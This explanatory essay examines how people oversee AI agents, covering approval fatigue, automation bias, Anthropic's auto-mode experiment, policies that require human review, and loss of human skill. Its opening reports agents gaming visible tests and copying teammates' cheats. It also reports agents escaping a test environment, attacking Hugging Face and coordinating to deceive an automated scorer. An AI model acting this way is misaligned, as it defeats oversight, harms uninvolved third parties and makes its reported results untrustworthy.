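An architect who runs several agents together also has to decide what they may read, as well as what they may do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents can therefore learn to cheat from a shared log of rejected work.

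Cheating can also harm people who have nothing to do with the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

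### Brandwine's case for the architect

Brandwine wants companies to rely less on approvers and more on limits set beforehand. He told The Register that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". A spending limit applies the same way however many requests come in. The shop can also test a limit on last year's complaints before it pays out any money, but it can't test in advance how attentive an employee will be at the end of the week.

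Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end" in place of constant approval. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it was acting for. If an agent writes a script that takes a service down, Brandwine holds whoever deployed the agent responsible, even if they never saw the script. Amazon hopes this will make employees think harder about how they deploy agents.

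CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond ‘Human in the Loop’* (2026), an article for customer service managers, sums up Amazon's position with the phrase "from approver to architect". It argues that a supervisor who works quickly through a queue of AI decisions is not a safeguard, and that companies would do better with automatic limits, a reliable audit trail and clearly assigned responsibility.

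Other large technology companies are moving the same way. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud described a future in which agents do much of the routine security work and people oversee them. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development, and warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". All of these companies sell AI products or the computing power to run them, and customers can use more of both if nobody has to approve each step. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Brandwine accepts that none of Amazon's safeguards is foolproof, and says the company is weighing the risk of untested software against the risk of falling behind.

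A few months earlier, Amazon had responded to website incidents by requiring extra reviews from senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four serious incidents on the company's retail website in a single week. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon's internal documents described a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes to software. The company replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the AI had not written faulty code; an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

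Brandwine could reasonably say that a senior engineer reviewing a major change is quite different from a clerk approving the fortieth payment of the day. But the wiki is harder to fit into his argument, because an agent that only gives advice needs no dangerous permissions, and the engineer who acted on the advice was presumably authorized to make the change. To prevent the incident, an architect would have had to know which pages were out of date and keep the agent away from them.

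By November, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, was also calling for stricter controls, limits on access and continuous monitoring while agents run, according to Skai.gr's *AWS* (2026), a Greek news report.

### What architects cannot foresee or change

One objection to relying on architects is that nobody can foresee everything an agent will do. The bookkeeper did not foresee the made-up purchase order, and an agent that did only what its architect had imagined would be much less useful. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often, but they don't expect failures ever to stop completely.

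Limiting an agent's effects answers part of this objection, because architects then don't have to predict its actions. A £500 daily cap on refunds holds whether the agent misread the policy, fell for a fraudster's story or found a shortcut that nobody had thought of. This works for payments, file deletions and messages, because other software can count and block them. Such limits don't prevent an agent from labelling a fly's steps one frame late or giving a customer false advice about their rights. Someone who knows the subject has to check the work for errors like these.

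A more serious objection is that the person who answers for an agent often has little say in how it works. When OpenAI introduced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh think this promises far too much. They argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

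- *Knowledge*: the user understands what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its settings change.
- *Observation*: the user can see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- *Control*: the user can restrict its tools and data, require confirmation for some actions and forbid others.
- *Timely intervention*: the user can pause, redirect or shut down the agent, or undo its work, before errors build up.

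Intervention depends on the other three conditions. A pause button is no use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. Yet in the systems that Passi and Singh observed, developers focused on intervention and sometimes control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to convenience, since a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent did, and partly to a market that favors agents that finish work smoothly.

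The shop's manager doesn't meet most of these conditions. The manager can rewrite the instruction at any time, but doesn't know how the agent weighs "quickly" against a policy it was never given, and learns about refunds from a monthly statement. The technician controls the payment settings but doesn't know the returns policy. They could have prevented the refund only by working together.

This complicates Brandwine's rule that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does. At Amazon, that person may well be an engineer who understands the permissions and can change them, while at the shop it is a manager who typed three words into a box. The rule gives the manager a good reason to be careful but doesn't provide any new way to do so.

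Passi and Singh recommend that developers offer detailed settings and explain how each one affects the agent's behaviour. They want deployers to decide who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo its work, and to give those people the time, training and authority to do so. The shop could start by showing the employee who handles complaints how to switch off refunds and telling her that she is allowed to do it.

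## Watching and approving a running system

The shop's employee has to notice a problem with refunds before she can switch them off. Suppose she keeps the agent's activity open on a second screen while she answers the phone. Nearly every refund is correct, so for days she sees nothing she needs to act on, and the one refund she should stop looks much like the rest.

Pilots and plant operators have supervised automated systems for decades. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) argues that people are badly suited to this work. The longer people monitor a system, the more often they miss changes that matter, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. If the system is very reliable, they also become complacent and stop checking it. And because they no longer control the system directly, they lose track of what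 it is doing, so they are slow to take over when it fails. Engineers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

### Losing track

Kaber and Endsley give two examples from aviation in the 1980s. On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, an engine gradually failed while the autopilot compensated. The pilot didn't know about the engine until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. At Detroit in 1987, the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet began their take-off with the flaps and slats in the wrong position. The automatic system they relied on to warn them had failed. Only one person on board survived.

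*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment in which people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using stored rules. Participants had differing amounts of control over the system until it failed and they had to make the decisions themselves. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from working actively to taking in information passively.

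Their participants at least had an obvious failure to react to. The shop's agent keeps working when it misreads the returns policy, so the employee has to notice the failure as well as deal with it.

Psychologists divide *situation awareness* into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. In a simulation of a cargo ship in the Baltic Sea, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the helmsman's awareness with and without an autopilot, and under light and heavy workloads. The autopilot and the heavy workload each reduced awareness, and the two effects added up. Projection declined the most. This is a problem for approvers, who have to judge an action before it happens, often while doing other work.

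Involving people in every part of the work can also make the results worse. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students play a simple game in which they had to eliminate boxes moving towards the centre of a screen before time ran out, while a computer took over different parts of the job. The students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. They did worse when they worked out the strategy together with the computer. The game is very different from a payment system, but the result suggests that it matters which part of the work a person keeps, and that sharing a decision with a machine can be harder than making it alone.

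### Accepting a wrong answer

Even an attentive person can let a machine's mistake through, because seeing its answer affects their own. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The researchers had chosen a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

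| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong, although they had the images in front of them the whole time. So showing the bookkeeper the original invoice next to the agent's summary may not be enough if she reads the summary first and then glances at the invoice to confirm it.

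These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, because a real product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would soon lose its users' trust. Users would keep trusting a product that was wrong once in a thousand cases, and they might be even less prepared for the error.

Doctors make the same mistake with language models. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Half received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors. The physicians who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the course clearly did not fully protect the physicians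 from being misled.

Wrong AI advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made them much less accurate than they were without advice. People also defer more to a system when its output is hard to check. This is often true for people who approve the work of AI agents, since checking whether an agent chose the right dataset can take as long as choosing one.

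Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem because they use planted errors and fictional patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot called PreA assisted with consultations. If physicians were adopting its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians without it. The researchers found no significant difference in the notes on history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence on whether the physicians would have caught a serious error, because that depends on what they did in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

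Access to a good model does not automatically improve a doctor's work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians a language model and left the others with conventional resources. The model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since then, but doctors still have to know when to trust their output.

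### One dangerous command

The largest test of people approving an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which was making a commercial decision. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans run in "auto mode" instead of asking the user to approve each action. An automated check examines each action and blocks any it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the evidence for the change.

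Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text had changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

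Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the result. About five testers in six approved the dangerous command even when they had answered few prompts, so rest breaks alone would not have made them good approvers. They may not have read the prompts, may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

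That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that the 13.6% applies elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer has more reason to read the prompt when one command could delete their company's customer records. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

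Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gains if customers interrupt its agent less often. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more units of code for review. The 89% also doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, sees at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which suggests the check isn't blocking everything but doesn't show how many of those blocks were right.

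Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model rate the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The experiment is stronger evidence because the people and the check judged the same commands.

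Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because a developer who closely checks one database change a week is doing a very different job from a tester on the sixtieth prompt of the session.

### Commands and plans

In everyday use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of the permission prompts they see and 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

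The 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, since most commands are safe and should be approved. If 97% of the bookkeeper's invoices are genuine, she should approve 97% of them. The experiment shows how little the approvals mean, because the correct response there was to refuse.

The 39% also needs careful interpretation, because people reject plans for many reasons, and most have nothing to do with danger. The user may want a different design or may have remembered something they forgot to mention. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch, but it does show that users read plans and form opinions about them. A plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants, and the user sees it before the agent has done anything that would be a nuisance to undo. A permission prompt, by contrast, may show one line of code out of context while the user is thinking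 about something else.

The difference resembles the one in Kaber and Endsley's game, where students did best when they kept the strategy and gave up the execution. Reviewing a plan also moves the approver's work closer to the architect's. The bookkeeper might make better use of her ten minutes by reviewing a one-page plan for how the agent will handle this week's invoices than by checking forty separate payments, though she would still miss a fake invoice that fitted the plan.

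Many users have stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would probably run unchecked.

### What a person adds to an automated check

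A common argument for keeping a person in the loop is that two safeguards are better than one. Anthropic's figures show how much better. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

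If either safeguard could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person gains about half a percentage point. Using both would have stopped 76 percentage points more than a person alone.

The person contributes even less than the 13.6% suggests. People caught 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the check blocked, or nearly 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed. At the same rate, they would have caught about 17 of those 116. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, perhaps because they looked more ordinary. A second safeguard is only useful for what the first one misses, so catching 13.6% of dangerous commands would be quite valuable if they were the ones that the software couldn't recognise.

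Stopping those six commands, which the check let through, would have required a prompt for every action. If each tester had answered fifty prompts, the group would have answered more than 50,000. In real work, people would answer even more prompts for each dangerous command they stopped, because most sessions contain none. The interruptions could still be worthwhile where one mistake would be a disaster. Someone who runs a hospital's medication system may gladly accept thousands of them to prevent six errors, but would also want to know whether a better check could prevent the same errors with fewer interruptions.

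How a company combines the two safeguards matters more than whether it has both. The figure of 943 applies only if either one can stop a command. If the check instead only raised an alarm and the person had the final say, people who treated the alarm like an ordinary prompt would approve 800 of the 937 commands the check had blocked. Only 137 of the 1,053 would be stopped, so adding a person would remove most of the check's protection. An alarm would presumably make people more careful, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

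Auto mode mixes the two arrangements. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user can't approve some actions within auto mode, such as sending secret data to an outside address, and has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That rule makes sense if people are more careful about an action when they have to carry it out themselves.

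The experiment doesn't show what the remaining 110 commands had in common, and those are the ones that would do the damage. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has looked for the check's weak points by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Unlike training individual approvers, this kind of work can improve the check for every user at once.

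### Rules that require a person

Many laws and official policies allow a government to use an algorithm only if a person reviews its output, and the EU legally requires human oversight of some AI systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws.

The first flaw is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. They are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and training or explanations help little. The second, which follows from the first, is that the rule makes faulty algorithms acceptable by appearing to solve the problem. An agency can point to the human reviewer to defend an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend. Green calls this a false sense of security. The rule also lets the agency and the vendor escape accountability, since the reviewer is now held responsible for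 any error that gets through.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Eric Loomis challenged the use of a risk score in his sentencing. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using such scores, provided that judges received written warnings about them and did not let the scores determine the sentence. These safeguards depended on judges' ability to give a score its proper weight without knowing how it was calculated.

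There is little reason to expect people to correct a tool's errors reliably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants had used the score as their starting point. The same book cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. The judges did not follow the tool blindly, but to correct its errors they would have had to ignore it when it was wrong and follow it when it was right.

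Green proposes that governments adopt "institutional oversight" rather than remove the people and let the algorithms run. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If its justification relied on human oversight, it would need evidence that this form of oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Green calls this oversight institutional because the burden falls on the agency before the system runs instead of on a clerk while it is running.

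The existing rules can also be defended on grounds other than catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person, and a caseworker who listens can notice facts that were never in the data. That is a good reason to have caseworkers, but an agency should not also count them as protection against a faulty algorithm unless it has tested them in that role. The public review that Green proposes could also become a formality, but his evidence requirement is harder to satisfy with a signature because somebody has to produce a number.

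Green was writing about governments, mainly about algorithms that produce a single score or recommendation. The argument is at least as strong for AI agents, which require more decisions and leave the person less time for each. Time was already short in public offices. Green told the Financial Times in February 2025 that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules, according to the Ford School (2025), the public policy school where he teaches. The bookkeeper with ten minutes for forty prompts makes her firm's payments look supervised, and the approvals she gives when tired look the same in the firm's records as those she has considered.

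### When oversight works

People catch more errors when they are shown where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a green, amber or red light with a numerical rating of the recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

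The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. Half the recommendations were wrong, which is far more than a doctor should meet in practice. Still, the trial supports a better division of labour than the one Anthropic tested, in which the person and the check inspected the same commands separately. In the trial, the software directs the physician's attention to a few doubtful cases, and the physician supplies knowledge that the software may lack. The weakness is that a physician has even more reason to accept a wrong recommendation when it gets a green light.

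Explanations are less dependable. The medical education review reports that showing the reasons for an AI system's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging output from an AI system they knew was usually right, and concludes that giving them useful help is difficult. People also have to check the explanation itself, which often comes from the system that made the mistake.

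Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect measures that might do better with AI agents. Several of them change the order or the size of the decisions:

- The person records their own judgement before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer can't influence it.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, instead of asking about each step.
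- Software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the person sees only the rest.

Deciding first is probably the best protection against the mammogram problem, but it also removes most of the saving. If the bookkeeper has to match every invoice to its order before she sees the agent's answer, the firm hardly needs the agent. Deciding first makes sense for a few large payments.

Other measures concern the overseer's job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, and an overseer who doesn't benefit from the output. Most users of agents do benefit from it. The developer who approves Claude's command also wants the feature finished by the evening, and refusing delays that work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overseers must know they are allowed to override the system, must have practised on cases where it is known to be wrong, and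 must be able to slow the work down without damaging their careers. For example, if the bookkeeper's manager judges her by invoices per hour, stopping to query one hurts her record.

An organisation can also plant errors to test whether its overseers are paying attention. A firm might put a fake invoice among the forty each week, with the payment disabled, and see whether the bookkeeper refuses it. Anthropic's experiment essentially gave this test once to each of 1,053 people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses a planted error should get a break, a change of task or more training. They admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could misuse to judge an employee's performance. The monitoring may also teach people to look for planted errors, which needn't resemble real ones.

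Most of these proposals come from research on older kinds of automation, and few have been properly tested with AI agents. Users may also dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on the machine too much. They also worry about training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries, training may produce agents that write more confident summaries, leaving the next tired user with less information to judge by.

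One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts. Many Claude Code users have also had plenty of practice with approval prompts and have responded by turning them off. A second objection, that better-aligned agents will need less supervision, is stronger than Mitchell and colleagues allow, because an agent that rarely does anything dangerous does less damage when its approver is careless. But such an agent also gives the approver long stretches with nothing to find, which wear down attention. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that heavy use of AI erodes the expertise an overseer needs, though this happens more slowly than tiredness sets in during a single session.

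In a better week for the bookkeeper, software might compare the invoices with the orders and pay the routine ones within the limits she set. It would hold back three because the bank details were new or the amount was unusual, and give her the original documents without a recommendation. She would have an hour to review them, and her manager would not mind if all three were still unpaid on Friday. The firm would occasionally plant a fake among the three. If she kept missing the fakes, the firm would find out before a fraudster did that her approval was not preventing fraud.

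## What happens to human skill

The bookkeeper can spot a fake invoice because she spent years paying real ones by hand. Once software pays the routine invoices, she gets much less of that practice, and her successor may never get it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

### The person gets the hard part

Designers often automate a job because they think the person doing it is slow and unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the person is left with the rest. In the plants Bainbridge described, operators watched the automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

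Taking over from an automated system requires practice. Experienced operators move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may handle the plant like a beginner. They also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. And operators take over only when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

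Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge, which also depends on practice. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom lessons alone could replace this practice. The automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and nobody could expect later generations to have the same skills.

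Checking the computer's decisions is no easier. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because a person can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

Bainbridge also knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. People value the skills they have, and a job spent watching is boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

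This argument leaves open how quickly experts decline and which abilities they lose first.

### Doctors on the days without AI

Colonoscopy offers an unusually direct way to measure lost skill, because clinics already count how often doctors find growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after, measuring the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

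That share fell six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

If the software caused this, it did so very quickly. In addressing other explanations, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change in effort, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma is just as serious for the patient in either case.

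The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced the software to 1,382 afterwards. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. A simpler possibility is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

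A Norwegian trial found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
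| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. This result is uncertain for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. It is firmer for the experienced doctors and hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different growths.

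Other reviewers are cautious too. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinician deskilling only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of detection methods, calls the colonoscopy findings inconsistent. Clinics have good reason to keep measuring how well their doctors perform without AI, even though there is not yet good evidence of a decline.

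### What airline pilots kept

Airline pilots handed much of their work to computers decades ago. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with and without the automatic systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots could still fly by hand, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the flying aids off. When they flew the arrival without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot.

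The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were. All had trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. When Casner and colleagues took away the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum. Nearly all still knew how to tune the beacons, but their more serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

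Casner and colleagues also made some instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but often didn't work out what. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

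A 1971 study had found the same split in pilots who stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills but got worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations. Supervising an AI agent takes almost no hand-eye skill, so the supervisor depends on the kind of ability that fades without practice.

Following the automation closely may slow the loss of skill. Pilots whose minds wandered less made fewer navigation errors when they had to navigate themselves. But some people may concentrate better than others, whether or not a computer is flying. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group, so they couldn't show how well the pilots had navigated before relying on computers.

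### Learning with an assistant

Those pilots had learned to navigate before a computer did it for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who had an AI assistant while they were learning. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

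In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used a chatbot averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was in debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code, which anyone who reviews an agent's code needs to be able to do. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the chatbot learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

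Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had the chatbot, and found six ways of using it.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the chatbot write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to check and fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
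| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers might have learned well with any approach. Still, the two people with the best average also let the chatbot write their code.

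More than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or more, so the experiment shows that experienced people can fail to learn something new. It can't show what happens to someone who learns to program with AI from the start. It also lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

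*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants worked alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again, and those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. The people who asked may have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest.

Such results do not establish that AI is damaging learning across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody can yet tell. Experiments measure what people have learned, but only on a small scale. Records of everyday AI use cover far more people but do not show what they could do without AI.

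### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them.

The paper presents no new data. As evidence of skill loss, it cites the Polish colonoscopy study, a survey that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, a review of students who relied on chatbots, and recordings of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It also cites interviews with developers who felt distant from the code they had to review, and online posts by people who found supervising AI tedious.

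Most of this evidence is about people who used AI to do a task. None of these studies tested how well people oversee agents before and after several months of doing it. The survey can't show whether AI weakened people's thinking or whether less critical thinkers use AI more. The brain recordings show that people work differently while a model is helping them, but not what they will be able to do a year later.

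So the claim about oversight is an inference that rests largely on Bainbridge's reasoning. Someone who reviews work instead of doing it gets less practice, and so becomes a worse reviewer. This is plausible for the bookkeeper, who approves work in seconds and learns nothing from it, but less so for a developer who still practises reading code by closely reviewing an agent's code all day.

Mitchell and colleagues also treat tiredness, loss of awareness and loss of skill as parts of one decline, but these problems need different remedies. The testers who approved more dangerous commands late in a session would probably have recovered by the next morning, but rest won't teach a pilot to navigate by radio beacon.

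### Which skills still matter

Some of these skills may not be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software moved professionals from calculation to finding better tax strategies. They left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI tools spread.

People also learn new skills by working with AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as building for AI agents and directing them. Developers also said they were writing down standards and background knowledge they had kept in their heads, so that AI could use them. These are the developers' own accounts,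 and a survey can't show what the developers could now do without AI.

People who direct agents get plenty of practice at the skills of specifying tasks, testing results and reviewing work. Knowledge of the subject still helps. In Anthropic's coding sessions, it was more closely linked to success than having a software job was, so an accountant who knows the reconciliation rules may not need to learn to code.

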